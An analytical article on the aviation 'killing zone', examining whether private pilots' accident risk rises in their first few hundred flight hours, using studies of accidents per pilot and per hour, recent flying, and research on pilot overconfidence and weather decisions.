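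In a model that included both total flight hours and recent flying, the same study found that each additional 100 hours flown during the study period raised the odds of an accident by 33%, while total flight hours had no significant effect. This fits the suspicion that much of the apparent effect of experience on per-pilot accident rates comes from how much pilots fly. But the model could only fit a steady rise or fall in risk with total hours, so it could have missed a hump, as Knecht and Smith's first model did.

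Confusing the two kinds of rate also causes an error in Knecht's instructions for using the curve. Knecht divides the annual rate by 100 to get the risk per flight hour, because each band is 100 hours wide. In the worked example, an instrument-rated pilot goes from 347 to 633 hours in 861 days, and the calculation gives about a 1% chance of an accident per year. If pilots at that stage fly 275 hours a year, as the group does on average, the correct divisor is 275, which gives a chance under 0.4%.

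### How the rise could appear without any added danger

Knecht's curve could appear even if pilots without an instrument rating had 8.5 accidents per 100,000 hours at every level of experience. This would happen if the average pilot flew 31 hours a year at 77.5 total hours, 80 at 250, 113 at 500, and 48 at 2,000.

The first three figures are believable. Some people earn a private certificate and then hardly fly again, so they stay in the lowest bands, where they add to the number of pilots but have almost no accidents. Suppose every active pilot flies 80 hours a year, both in the first band and at 250 hours, and everyone at 250 hours is active. If 62% of the pilots in the first band have given up flying, the rate there will be 2.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.8 at 250 hours. That reproduces Knecht's rise, although active pilots are in no more danger at 250 hours than at 77.5.

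The average needs to be only 31 hours a year, which it would also be if half the pilots had stopped flying and the rest flew 62 hours. So 62% need not have stopped completely, a share that may seem too high for a study that included only pilots who had reported their hours between 2003 and 2007. Low activity is common even among pilots who keep flying. In Mills and Greenhaw's data, the median pilot with an ordinary private medical flew about 30 hours a year, excluding those who reported no recent flying.

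The 1995 cutoff strengthens the link between total hours and current activity. A pilot with 100 hours could have flown almost nothing since the checkride, while one with 500 hours must have averaged at least 34 hours a year since then. Because everyone in the group qualified within the same 12.7 years, the pilots with more hours are mostly those who fly more, so accidents per pilot would tend to rise with total hours even if the risk per hour stayed constant.

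The fall after 500 hours is harder to explain by differences in annual flying. If the risk per hour were constant, pilots with 2,000 hours would be flying only 48 hours a year, but they must have averaged at least 150 to reach that total. If they still fly that much, their rate of 4.0 per 1,000 pilots equals at most about 2.7 accidents per 100,000 hours, less than a third of the group's average. This estimate is rough, because there are few such pilots, the weighting may pull the curve too low, and some of their hours may be safer professional flying. Still, adjusting for hours flown makes the decline steeper, though it could remove the earlier rise.

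Knecht's rates can't establish the surprising part of Craig's claim, which is that new private pilots become more dangerous before they become safer.

A researcher could use the medical records to help settle it by adding up the recent hours flown in each band and dividing the band's accidents by that total. But Knecht reports the hours only for the two groups as a whole.

### The missing identifier

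Knecht ends the report by asking the FAA and the NTSB to use the same identification number for each pilot. The FAA already had one, called UniqueID, which linked its list of pilots to its medical files. The NTSB's accident records didn't include it, so researchers had to match pilots by name or certificate number. Certificate numbers were unreliable because they were often the pilot's Social Security number until 2002, when the FAA began issuing new ones for privacy. So a pilot could have one number in the FAA's files and another in the NTSB's. Knecht and Smith didn't learn about UniqueID until late in their project because neither FAA database had a public manual.

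The two agencies apparently still had no shared number in early 2024. *Pilot Incapacitation* (Ding and Zinke, 2024) describes how the NTSB sent the FAA a password-protected file of pilots' identities every two months. An FAA employee compared it with the agency's register by certificate number, first name, last name and date of birth, and accepted a match if at least three of the four agreed. The employee then checked the failures by hand for mistakes such as a swapped day and month. The agencies were revising the arrangement at the time, so it may have changed since.

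A shared number would let researchers include far more pilots, which would make the rates at high hours more stable. Researchers would still need to know how much pilots fly, so Knecht and Smith also suggested asking pilots at each medical for their hours over the previous twelve months instead of six. Since 2017, however, pilots who choose BasicMed have been able to fly without renewing their FAA medicals. Mills and Greenhaw therefore had to rely on flight hours that the typical BasicMed pilot had reported about four years earlier.

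## Other studies of flight experience and accident risk

Knecht reported flying hours for only two large groups of pilots, but an older American study estimated them at each level of experience. Accidents per pilot in that study rise and then fall with experience, much as in Knecht's curves, but accidents per hour fall throughout.

### The same accidents divided by pilots and by hours

Richard Golaszewski published the study in 1983, and the FAA later relied on it to defend a rule that made airline pilots retire at 60. He took the 1976–1980 accidents from NTSB records and the flight hours from FAA medical forms. In *Age 60 Study, Part III*, Kay, Hillman and colleagues (1994) repeated the calculation for the FAA with a new database that combined the two agencies' files. They counted 18,101 accidents among pilots of every kind, from students to airline captains. The two middle columns below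 are calculated from their published totals.

| Total flight hours | Hours flown per pilot a year | Accidents per 1,000 pilots a year | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 26 | 3.4 | 12.8 |
| 101–500 | 68 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| 501–1,000 | 131 | 10.8 | 8.2 |
| 1,001–5,000 | 292 | 16.6 | 5.7 |
| Over 5,000 | 547 | 12.1 | 2.2 |

A pilot with 1,001 to 5,000 hours was about five times as likely to have an accident in a given year as one with up to 100 hours, but flew eleven times as much. Each hour was therefore less than half as dangerous. In these data, the accident rate per pilot rises and then falls with experience only because pilots at different experience levels fly different amounts.

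Golaszewski's own per-hour rates are slightly higher, at 14.3 in the lowest band and 12.3 in the next, because they also include accidents for which the pilot's recent hours were missing. The bands rank in the same order.

The second column helps explain how Knecht's curve could rise even if risk per hour stayed constant. Annual flying would have to climb from about 31 hours at 77.5 total hours to 113 at 500. In the late 1970s, pilots in the three lowest bands of total hours flew about 26, 68 and 131 hours a year. These figures aren't exact evidence about Knecht's pilots, who flew 25 years later and had all qualified recently, but they show that annual flying can climb with total hours about as steeply as that explanation requires.

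### How far to trust the lowest bands

Golaszewski ran no statistical tests, but the gap between accident rates of 12.8 and 10.9 is far larger than chance would produce, given 2,637 accidents in the lowest band and 4,980 in the next. The figures for hours flown are less reliable than the accident counts.

Private and student pilots needed a medical only every two years at the time, so only about half of them filled in a form in any one year. To estimate a year's flying, the researchers doubled each pilot's six-month figure, then doubled it again to account for the pilots who hadn't filled in a form that year. This method works badly for beginners, because someone who gets a medical before the first lesson reports no flying and adds nothing to the estimated hours, but any accident they have during training still counts.

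There may be many such people. Summed over the five years, Golaszewski's lowest band contains about 839,000 more pilots than the recount but hardly any more hours, probably because Kay and colleagues excluded everyone whose total or recent hours were zero. If the true hours in the lowest band were 17% higher than the estimate, its accident rate would drop to that of the next band. That increase amounts to only about four hours for each of the 839,000. The estimate could also be too high, because a student who reports 20 hours and then gives up is credited with two years of flying at the same pace.

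So it isn't certain that the rate per hour falls between the first band and the second, and it might even rise a little. A rise as steep as Knecht's is much harder to reconcile with these figures. Knecht's per-pilot rate is 2.6 times as high at 250 hours as at 77.5. For the rate per hour to rise that much between the two bands, beginners would have had to fly three times the estimated hours. The lowest band also includes lessons with an instructor on board, which ought to lower its rate and make a later rise easier to see.

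A narrow peak could still exist within the second band, which covers 400 hours. If pilots with 101 to 200 hours did a third of the band's flying and had 15 accidents per 100,000 hours, the band's other pilots would need a rate of about 8.9 to give the observed average. That is believable, because pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours had a rate of 8.2. Craig's zone could therefore exist in a modest form, with risk per hour slightly above that of beginners for the first hundred hours or so after training.

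Kay and colleagues objected instead that Golaszewski had mixed professional pilots with private ones. Airline pilots fly many hours with few accidents, so they lower the accident rate in any band that includes them. This must account for much of the drop at the top of the table.

Their own data allow a partial check, because they include separate figures for holders of the third-class medical certificate, the kind that private pilots and students need. Between 1976 and 1988 (excluding 1986, for which many records were lost), third-class holders aged 30 to 69 with more than 500 total hours and more than 50 hours in the past year had 6.4 accidents per 100,000 hours. The other third-class holders of the same ages had 13.4. Professional flying can't explain much of that difference, but the comparison doesn't separate total experience from recent practice.

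### Recent flying

Recent flight hours predict accidents per hour at least as well as total flight hours do. In the recount of the 1976–1980 data, pilots who had flown up to 20 hours in the past year had 17.9 accidents per 100,000 hours. The rate fell to 14.0, 11.4 and 8.8 in the next three bands, and was 2.3 among pilots who had flown more than 400 hours.

Splitting the pilots by both measures gives an odd result.

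| | Up to 1,000 total hours | Over 1,000 total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 hours in the past year | 13.9 | 30.5 |
| Over 50 hours in the past year | 9.4 | 3.5 |

Among pilots who fly regularly, those with more total experience have fewer accidents per 100,000 hours. But among pilots who seldom fly, the more experienced appear to have more than twice as many as the less experienced. One possible explanation is that experienced pilots who get out of practice trust too much in skills they have lost.

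However, the method alone might produce much of the 30.5. Kay and colleagues estimated a year's flying from the previous 90 days for pilots who had accidents, and from the six months before the medical for everyone else. An experienced pilot might fly 100 hours a year, mostly in summer. After an accident in early spring, the records might show only 10 hours in the previous 90 days, which would count as 40 hours a year. An estimate from the same pilot's medical form could easily fall in the other row.

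Few experienced pilots really fly so little, so a few such errors would be enough to distort their rate. The top right cell contains 680 accidents, and the cell below it contains 7,420. If 370 of the 680 belonged in the lower cell, the rate for experienced pilots who seldom fly would be about 14, close to the rate for less experienced pilots.

Kay and colleagues also looked at pilots with a first-class medical, the kind that airline captains need, and more than 2,000 total hours. Whether these pilots had 2,000 hours or over 10,000 made no detectable difference to their accident rate, but the rate was far lower among those who had flown more in the past year. Across ages 30 to 59, pilots who had flown up to 100 hours that year had 18.6 accidents per 100,000 hours, and those who had flown more than 700 had 0.56.

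Practice can hardly explain a 33-fold difference. Pilots who fly more than 700 hours a year are usually paid to fly, often in an airliner with a second pilot, while those who fly 60 are probably flying small aircraft for pleasure. Between 1983 and 1988, 71% of accidents among pilots with first-class medical certificates occurred in general aviation and only 3% on airline flights.

A comparison within one kind of flying is more informative. According to Kay and colleagues, Guide and Gibson (1991) studied pilots of small commuter airlines and air taxis, which are charter flights in small aircraft. In each of seven age groups, pilots who had flown more than 400 hours in the past year had about a third the accident rate of those who had flown 101 to 400. This doesn't prove that practice caused the difference, since the busier pilots may have flown longer trips with fewer landings per hour.

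The FAA's BasicMed study is consistent with the finding that recent flying lowers risk, even though pilots who had flown more hours recently had higher odds of an accident. Those odds were per pilot, not per hour. Someone who flew 200 hours instead of 100 had 33% higher odds over twice as much flying, so the risk per hour was about a third lower.

### Hours in the aircraft type

A pilot with thousands of flight hours may have almost none in the aircraft they are about to fly. Taylor (2014) examined 1,007 official reports on British accidents in fixed-wing aircraft from 2005 to 2011, 55 of them fatal, for *UK General Aviation Accidents*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds. For comparison, Taylor surveyed British general aviation pilots in 2011, recruiting them through flying clubs and schools. The pilots in the accidents had more total hours than the surveyed pilots but fewer hours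 in the aircraft type.

The first half of that result is weak evidence about skill, since people who fly a lot have more total hours and more chances to crash. By the same reasoning, the pilots who had accidents should also have had more hours in type. They had fewer, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the aircraft adds to the risk. However, the survey relied on volunteers, and pilots who seldom change aircraft may have been more likely to answer it.

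American insurers seem to hold a similar view. According to the magazine Aviation Safety, underwriters may prefer a pilot with 1,000 total hours, 500 of them in the model to be insured, to one with 10,000 hours and none in the model. They charge more to pilots with under 100 or under 500 total hours but give little further discount to very experienced pilots. The magazine describes no surcharge for a pilot with 200 hours over one with 80, which one would expect if insurers believed in a killing zone. Prices may partly reflect custom, though. One insurer, Avemco, reported in 2013 that its own discounts for experience made little sense for accidents on the ground.

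Accident rates per flight hour for pilots with different amounts of time in type would be much more useful. The NTSB records time in type for pilots who crash, but the FAA doesn't ask for it on its medical forms, so nobody can calculate these rates from the two agencies' files.

Of the three measures, recent hours are the best-supported predictor of risk per hour, although their effect is hard to separate from that of the kind of flying a pilot does. Total hours help predict risk among private pilots, but seem to stop doing so by about 2,000 hours. Hours in type may well be a better predictor than total hours, but the only support for this is Taylor's survey and insurers' judgement.

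### Commuter, air-taxi and military pilots

Some of the most careful studies follow professional pilots, who have usually passed through Craig's range before the study begins. *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement* (Li et al., 2003) followed 3,306 American commuter and air-taxi pilots, aged 45 to 54 at the start, from 1987 to 1997. They flew 12.9 million hours and had 66 crashes, or about 0.5 per 100,000 hours. After adjustment for age, pilots who began with 5,000 to 9,999 total hours had a 57% lower risk of crashing than those who began with fewer.

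The size of that benefit is uncertain because only 66 crashes were divided between several groups. The comparison group also runs up to 5,000 hours, so the study can't show what happens at 200 or 500. It probably included hardly any pilots at those levels, because American rules require at least 500 hours even for a second-in-command, according to an article on air-taxi accidents (Budde, 2021).

An earlier study of the same kind of flying compared 725 pilots who had crashed between 1983 and 1988 with 1,555 others. According to *Pilot Age and Accident Rates Report 3* (Broach, Joseph and Schroeder, 2003), which summarizes the study, age alone made no significant difference to crash risk. Once the researchers allowed for total and recent flight hours, older pilots had a higher risk, which suggests that their experience had been offsetting the effect of age. Pilots who had crashed or violated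 a rule in the previous three years were also more likely to crash.

The FAA's 2003 reports group professional pilots by age instead of flight hours, so they can't test for a killing zone directly. In *Pilot Age and Accident Rates Report 4*, Broach, Joseph and Schroeder (2003) calculated accidents per hour flown for airline, commuter and air-taxi pilots from 1988 to 1997. The youngest and oldest pilots had the highest rates. Broach and colleagues also describe how Guide and Gibson's results depended on the denominator. Accidents per 1,000 airline-qualified or commercial pilots formed a U when plotted against age, while accidents per hour among commuter and air-taxi pilots varied little with age.

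Military records could help because they show exactly how much each pilot has flown, but researchers have mostly used them to study other questions. Rashid's *Statistical Analysis of U.S. Navy Major Aircraft Accident Rates* compares groups of A-4, A-7 and F-4 pilots by accidents per hundred pilots, not per hour. The US Air Force study *Influence of Personnel Factors on Air Force Fighter Mishaps via Bayesian Regression* treats all the pilots of one type of fighter as a single community. Communities whose pilots had flown 10 more hours in the past year had, on average, a 5% lower rate of flight mishaps. This agrees with the civilian evidence on recent flying, but the study compares averages for whole communities, so it can't show which pilots crashed.

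### Dying in an accident and making an error

Studies of flight experience often measure something other than the chance of an accident. For example, researchers can use accident records to study who died or whose errors investigators recorded. Either result might vary with flight hours even if the risk of an accident didn't.

Ison (2015), in *Comparative Analysis of Accident and Non-Accident Pilots*, reviews a study by O'Hare, Chalmers and Scuffham (2006), which found that 5.1% of accidents were fatal when the pilot had under 1,000 hours and 16.7% when the pilot had more. The odds that an accident was fatal were 3.72 times as high for the experienced group, or 1.67 times as high after adjustment for other factors, such as the purpose of the flight. This means that experienced pilots' accidents were more likely to be fatal. Ison takes it to mean that experienced pilots were more likely to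 have a fatal accident, but that also depends on how often they had accidents. If they had a quarter as many accidents per hour, they would still have had fewer fatal ones per hour.

American figures point the same way. In AOPA's data for 2006, accidents among pilots with up to 500 hours were about two thirds as likely to be fatal as those of other pilots, perhaps because beginners damage many aircraft in low-speed landing accidents. If the pattern holds within Craig's range, fatal accidents should peak at higher flight hours than accidents in general, and the hump in Craig's first two editions should come somewhat later than it would in a count of all accidents from the same years.

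Ison reports that Li, Baker and Grabowski (2001) found pilot error less often in general aviation crashes when the pilot had more hours, but that flight hours made no significant difference among airline crashes. The share of crashes that involve error is a poor guide to how often pilots make errors, because it also depends on how often crashes have other causes. If inexperienced pilots had eight crashes from error and two from mechanical failure per 100,000 hours, and experienced pilots had four and one, error would account for 80% of the crashes in both groups, even though the experienced pilots would crash half as often.

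Ison's own study was designed to fix the lack of a comparison group. It compared 19,821 pilots from the NTSB's accident files with 1,829 pilots who had never had an accident, recruited through aviation websites. A statistical model that used flight time, age, certificate and other details correctly identified 98.9% of the accident pilots but only 34.9% of the others, or about 93% of all the pilots. Labelling every pilot an accident pilot would have been right 92% of the time, so the model improved very little on that. Differences between the groups may also reflect who answers surveys on aviation websites.

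David Hunter's survey of American pilots, which Ison also describes, had a better design. Hunter (2001) recorded pilots' hours and attitudes first, then searched the NTSB's files for accidents over the next five and a half years. Pilots with and without accidents differed significantly in flight time, and Hunter concluded that accident involvement is associated with exposure, however exposure is measured. A survey like this could estimate the risk per hour at each level of experience if it also had yearly updates on how much each pilot had flown.

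### Which studies could have found a peak below 500 hours

None of these studies found a peak in accidents per hour below 500 hours of flight experience, but most of them couldn't have detected one. Only Golaszewski's data both cover beginners and include the hours flown at each level of experience.

| Study | Levels of experience compared | Could it have shown a peak below 500 hours? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
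| Knecht | Bands of 100 hours, from 45 | Yes, but only per pilot | Rate per pilot rises until about 500 hours without an instrument rating, 830 with one |
| Golaszewski, recounted by Kay and colleagues | 0–100, 101–500 and three higher bands | Yes, if large or broad | No peak per hour; per pilot, highest at 1,001–5,000 |
| Kay and colleagues, first-class medicals | Three bands, from 2,000 hours | No, starts too high | No effect of total hours |
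| *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement* | Under 5,000 against higher bands | No, starts too high | 57% lower risk at 5,000–9,999 hours |
| FAA's BasicMed study | Steady trend across all hours | No, the model allowed no peak | No significant effect of total hours |
| Taylor | Averages, and bands of 1,000 hours | No, bands too wide | Accident pilots had more total hours, fewer in type |
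| O'Hare, Chalmers and Scuffham | Under and over 1,000 hours | No, and it measured deaths once in an accident | Accidents deadlier above 1,000 hours |

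## Confidence growing faster than skill

If flying does become more dangerous after the checkride, the most popular explanation is that new pilots grow overconfident. Flight Safety Australia's *I'm good, just ask me* lists pilots misjudging their own ability among the causes of crashes in bad weather, and Craig's first edition gave a similar account of the killing zone. This explanation holds only if pilots' confidence rises faster than their skill over the first few hundred hours, confident pilots accept flights they should refuse, and those flights cause enough accidents to produce the peak.

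The first premise requires more than overconfidence. Suppose flights were rated for difficulty from 1 to 10. At 60 hours, a pilot can handle flights rated up to 3 and accepts nothing harder. At 200 hours, the pilot can handle flights up to 5 but accepts flights up to 7. At 600 hours, the pilot can handle 7 and accepts 7.5. The pilot's skill improves throughout, but the danger is greatest at 200 hours, when the gap between what the pilot accepts and what the pilot can handle is widest. If the gap were equally wide at every stage, overconfidence could cause many accidents without causing a peak.

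The main rival explanation is that pilots might judge their own skill correctly but still take on harder flights, because they want to go somewhere and no longer need an instructor's permission.

### Three ways of being overconfident

A pilot who expects to make eight good crosswind landings out of ten but makes five has overestimated their skill. One who claims to be better than 70% of private pilots but is better than only 40% has ranked themselves too high. One who is sure the cloud ahead is at 3,000 feet when it is at 1,500 is too certain of a judgement.

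The psychologist David Dunning gives an example of overconfidence in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), the transcript of a talk. When Americans are asked in which season the earth is closest to the sun, they are about 80% sure of their answer, but only 15% correctly choose winter.

These errors can occur separately, and they affect safety differently. A pilot who wrongly believes they are above average may still know they couldn't survive in cloud, and turn back. Another who is modest about their flying may fly into cloud because they are certain the cloud base is higher than it is.

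### How beginners' confidence develops

The best laboratory evidence for the first premise is Sanchez and Dunning's *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018). In four of their six studies, people learned to make judgments from several imperfect clues, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. The beginners weren't overconfident at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this a "beginner's bubble" and attribute it to theories people formed from very little experience. Later cases contradicted those theories, so confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved. Confidence then began to rise again.

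The other two studies were about knowledge of personal finance. Self-ratings rose sharply among young adults, then levelled off until late adulthood, when they rose again, while actual knowledge increased slowly throughout. Both studies compared people of different ages, so some of the pattern could come from differences between generations.

The Learning Scientists' *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence* describes a similar finding from an experiment in which people diagnosed illnesses from symptoms. One group had no help, another studied a list of illnesses beforehand, and a third could consult the list throughout. Those who had only studied the list beforehand were the least accurate and the most overconfident. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *A little bit of science knowledge is a dangerous thing* reports that the gap between people's confidence and their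 knowledge of science is widest among those with intermediate knowledge.

A formal course can also lead people to claim knowledge they don't have. Dunning asked students at the end of a psychology and law class whether they knew concepts that his team had made up. 83% claimed some knowledge of them, far more than in a comparison class, and some of the effect remained two years later.

Writers on aviation more often cite the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. By itself, this effect would predict the widest gap between confidence and skill among complete beginners, and therefore no later rise in danger. The beginner's bubble fits Craig's claim better because it starts after some learning.

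None of Sanchez and Dunning's six studies involved pilots, and it isn't obvious that a bubble of overconfidence in flying would occur between 50 and 350 hours. In the diagnosis tasks, the bubble appeared after a few cases. Student pilots make dozens of landings before the checkride, so a bubble that formed as quickly would appear during training, while the instructor could still veto flights. It would then have to last for years to span Craig's zone. AeroVFR's *Ou l’effet Dunning-Kruger appliqué à l’aviation* (2023), a French article that applies the effect to that zone, says pilots fly an average of about 12 to 14 hours a year after getting their licence. At that pace, a pilot would need more than two decades to get from 50 hours to 350.

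AeroVFR also cites the peaks of Knecht's curves, which it wrongly attributes to the NTSB, but Knecht had no data on confidence. The idea that pilots' accidents follow a curve like that of beginners' confidence still needs testing, so the resemblance between the two curves can't serve as evidence for it.

A bubble of overconfidence might last longer in flying than in a laboratory. People diagnosing invented diseases soon discover their mistakes, but a pilot who makes a bad decision about the weather usually lands safely. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* reports research by Stephen Walmsley and colleagues on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. A pilot who gets through bad weather by luck may conclude that the decision to fly was sound, and become more confident without becoming more skilful.

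### What pilots think of their own ability

People can be overconfident about flying before their first lesson. According to *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, many people with no flying experience have some confidence that they could land a small aircraft in an emergency, and become more confident after watching a three-minute video of a pilot landing one. This supports the idea that a little information increases confidence, but it also means that some beginners, unlike those in the diagnosis tasks, don't start out humble.

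*The Dunning-Kruger Effect and SIUC University’s Aviation Students* (Pavel, Robertson and Harrison, 2012) compared students' scores on a pilot knowledge test with their estimates of their own ability. Low scorers greatly overestimated themselves and high scorers underestimated themselves. This pattern can appear even if weak students are no worse than strong ones at judging their own ability. If a whole class guesses 70%, a student who scores 50% has overestimated by 20 points and one who scores 90% has underestimated by 20. Dunning replies that there are established ways to correct for this problem and that researchers have used them to examine the effect. Even after such a correction, comparing weak and strong students at one moment wouldn't show how their confidence changes as they gain experience.

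Other results suggest that pilots have a fair idea of what they know. In *Consistency of aviation students*, students on a private pilot course answered the same questions from the FAA's knowledge exam twice in one session and rated how consistent they had been. In the first session, these ratings correlated at .55 with their actual consistency.

Researchers from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and the University of South Alabama gave 204 pilots a 95-question test on aviation weather. According to Flying's *Embry Riddle research shows many pilots struggle to understand weather*, private pilots without an instrument rating got 57% right, those with the rating 62%, and commercial pilots 65%. More confident pilots generally knew more, though everyone might still have been too confident. The researchers didn't group the pilots by flight hours, so we can't tell from their results whether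 the gap between confidence and knowledge widens in Craig's zone.

In *Safety at high altitude*, Luciani, Veneziani and colleagues (2022) surveyed 80 Italian pilots and found that those with more than 20 years' experience were somewhat more self-confident than the rest (correlation .24). Confidence could keep growing without causing a late rise in accidents if skill caught up with it. But comparing pilots above and below 20 years' experience doesn't show how confidence changes in the first few hundred hours.

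The first premise is plausible but untested, because none of these studies measured both confidence and skill in the same pilots as they gained flight hours.

### Who turns back from bad weather

Researchers have tested the second premise mainly by putting pilots in a simulator, making the weather worse and recording who continues. A pilot without an instrument rating should clearly refuse to fly into cloud or poor visibility.

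*Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* (Wiegmann and Goh, 2000) tested 32 pilots without an instrument rating, 20 of them students. Their visual flight time ranged from 30 to about 259 hours, and most were near the start of Craig's zone or just below it. Each pilot set out on a simulated 85-nautical-mile flight. After about 45 minutes, visibility dropped from five miles to two and the cloud base fell from 5,000 feet to 1,500, which made visual flight illegal. Ten pilots diverted within the five minutes allowed, and the other 22 flew on until the simulation stopped. The experiment also appeared in a journal as *Visual Flight Rules Flight Into Instrument Meteorological Conditions* (Goh and Wiegmann, 2001).

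The pilots who continued rated their own skill and judgement at 4.64 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant an average pilot, compared with 4.25 for those who diverted. The difference was only just statistically significant. Flight hours and certificates didn't differ significantly between the groups, so confidence, unlike experience, predicted whether a pilot continued.

The pilots who continued were also more optimistic about their own mistakes. They estimated that pilot error causes 39% of accidents in general, but gave only a 21% chance that it would cause an accident of their own. The pilots who diverted gave nearly equal figures, 28% and 30%.

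These results support the second premise, but they don't show that the more confident pilots were overconfident. Wiegmann and Goh did not test skill, and pilots with equal hours can differ greatly in ability, so those who continued might have been better at handling the aircraft. (As a group, the 32 pilots must have ranked themselves too high, because they rated themselves above the average pilot although most were still students.) The ratings also combine answers from before and after the flight, and a pilot who had just decided to continue might have given a higher rating to justify the decision.

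However, a later experiment, *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions* (Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, 2002), found that pilots with more flight experience flew less far into bad weather before they diverted. This fits the later part of Craig's pattern, in which danger declines with experience. If decisions about weather also caused the earlier rise in danger, the least experienced pilots should turn back sooner than those with a few hundred hours. The correlation doesn't show this, but it measures only a steady trend and could miss a rise followed by a fall.

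Experience doesn't always make pilots more cautious. In a simulated flight along a coast beneath low cloud, pilots who continued tolerated more risk than those who turned back, and they also tended to fly more and hold higher qualifications. Confidence and risk-taking don't always go together either. In Luciani and colleagues' survey, their correlation was −.12, too weak to distinguish from zero, though the questionnaire's measure of risk-taking wasn't very reliable.

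Pilots may also continue a flight for reasons unrelated to confidence in their own skill. In *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking*, Harris, Fein and Machin (2022) reviewed ten studies that included commercial pilots and found pressure to continue the flight, a growing acceptance of risk, or both in every one. Because accidents are so rare, breaking a rule usually seems to have no consequences, and pilots can come to regard it as normal. Private pilots don't have to please an employer, but they may want to impress their passengers.

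Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where a wrong decision can't kill anyone. In *Dimensions of Pilot Experience and their Contribution to Adverse Weather Decision Making*, Udo-Imeh warns against extrapolating from simulators to real flights and says it is unclear which aspects of experience affect the chance of an accident when pilots meet bad weather in flight.

### When misreading the weather looks like overconfidence

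AVweb's *Dunning-Kruger In Aviation* objects that accident reports often don't reveal whether a pilot who flew into cloud knew about it and expected to cope, or didn't realise how bad the weather was.

In Wiegmann and Goh's experiment, misreading the weather mattered more than self-rated skill. Visibility was two miles. On average, the pilots who diverted estimated it correctly, while those who continued overestimated it by 1.41 miles. The second group's average estimate of about 3.4 miles was above the three miles that American rules usually require, so many of them may have believed they were still flying legally.

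In a statistical model predicting which pilots would continue, the visibility estimate had the most weight (.93), followed by self-rated skill (.60) and how often pilots said they took risks (−.56). The last weight is negative because pilots who continued reported taking risks slightly less often. The model classified 87% of the pilots correctly, compared with 69% for predicting that everyone would continue. Wiegmann and Goh chose candidate variables that had already distinguished the two groups, so the model would probably be less accurate for new pilots.

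The pilots estimated visibility after the simulation had ended, so those who continued might have remembered better weather because they had continued. But other evidence suggests that pilots do misread the weather. Both groups in the experiment placed the cloud base, which was at 1,500 feet, more than 2,200 feet too high. According to *Pilot Weather Assessment*, pilots in a simulator tended to overestimate the height of the cloud base when visibility was good, and instrument-rated pilots judged it no better than the others. People can make this perceptual mistake without thinking highly of their own skill.

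The results of Wiegmann and colleagues' 2002 experiment are also better explained by pilots misreading the weather than by their being reluctant to abandon a journey. Pilots who met bad weather early in the flight flew into it for longer than those who met it late, and they estimated the conditions more optimistically. If pilots had continued because of the time and effort they had already spent, those who met the weather late should have continued for longer.

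Real accidents seem to show the opposite, but the location of a crash doesn't reveal the pilot's motive. Flight Safety Australia describes an analysis of 77 cross-country accidents in New Zealand, in which those related to weather happened closer to the destination than the others did. That could be because weather has more time to change later in a trip and the forecast is older by then.

Investigators who know how a flight ended can easily confuse overconfidence with ignorance. AOPA's *Accident analysis too much confidence* quotes an official finding that listed the pilot's "overconfidence in his abilities" as a factor in the crash of a Cessna in heavy snow on a dark night. The pilot had set out into known bad weather, so ignorance is a less likely explanation here than in many crashes. But if the investigators inferred overconfidence from his decision to fly, their finding isn't independent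 evidence of why he flew. AOPA's search of seven or eight years of accident records found the word "overconfidence" in only six accidents, five of them fatal.

Overconfidence and misreading the visibility can overlap, because a pilot can be too certain of an estimate. A pilot who doesn't know that their estimates are often wrong will fly on when the estimate is barely above the legal limit, instead of leaving a margin. Wiegmann and Goh asked pilots what the visibility was but not how sure they were. A better experiment would record confidence before the flight and tell half the pilots the true visibility. If confident pilots continued even when they knew it was two miles, misreading it couldn't be the reason.

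### How many accidents such flights could cause

Flying visually into bad weather is too rare to cause a large peak in total accidents. Wiegmann and Goh report that it accounted for 2.5% of more than 14,000 American general aviation accidents from 1990 to 1997. In AOPA's figures for noncommercial aeroplanes in 2024, weather accounted for nearly the same share.

In the 1990s data, these accidents were fatal 75% of the time, compared with 18% for other accidents, and accounted for about a tenth of all fatal accidents.

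Suppose that beginners never flew into bad weather by mistake, that pilots in the killing zone had accidents from doing so at three times the average rate, and that all other risks were the same for both groups. Pilots in the zone would then have about 8% more accidents than beginners and about a third more fatal ones. Overconfidence about weather could therefore produce a modest hump in fatal accidents, but one much smaller than the 2.6-fold rise in Knecht's curve.

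Overconfident pilots can also get into trouble in clear weather, by landing in a strong crosswind, flying low to show off or stretching their fuel. Counting these flights would make the third premise more plausible, but researchers would need to define in advance which flights a pilot should have refused. Otherwise they could count every flight that ended badly, and no accident data could disprove the premise. Landing accidents, for example, are common, and many happen on ordinary flights that any instructor would have approved.

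Accident severity offers a partial test of the third premise. Wiegmann and Goh cite several studies in which poor decisions were more common in fatal accidents and clumsy handling was more common in minor ones. If bad decisions caused most of the extra accidents among less experienced pilots, those accidents should be unusually deadly. In AOPA's 2006 data, less experienced pilots' accidents were less deadly than other pilots' accidents, so the data don't support the premise.

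### Whether training in judgement reduces accidents

If overconfidence causes accidents, training pilots to judge risks and recognise their limits should prevent some accidents. The FAA has promoted such training since the 1980s. The courses warn pilots about five hazardous attitudes, including a sense of invulnerability, and teach them how to work through a decision. According to the FAA, pilots who took the training alongside the standard course made about 10% to 50% fewer errors of judgement when tested in flight. The agency also cites an operator flying about 400,000 hours a year whose accident rate fell by 54% after it adopted the training materials.

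The in-flight tests are the better evidence because they compared trained pilots with others, but they measured errors rather than accidents. The operator's result is about accidents, but other changes at the company could have contributed, and its pilots were professionals.

A trial of training for private pilots would need to follow about 12,000 trained pilots and 12,000 others for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in accidents. This estimate assumes the accident rate of Knecht's pilots without an instrument rating.

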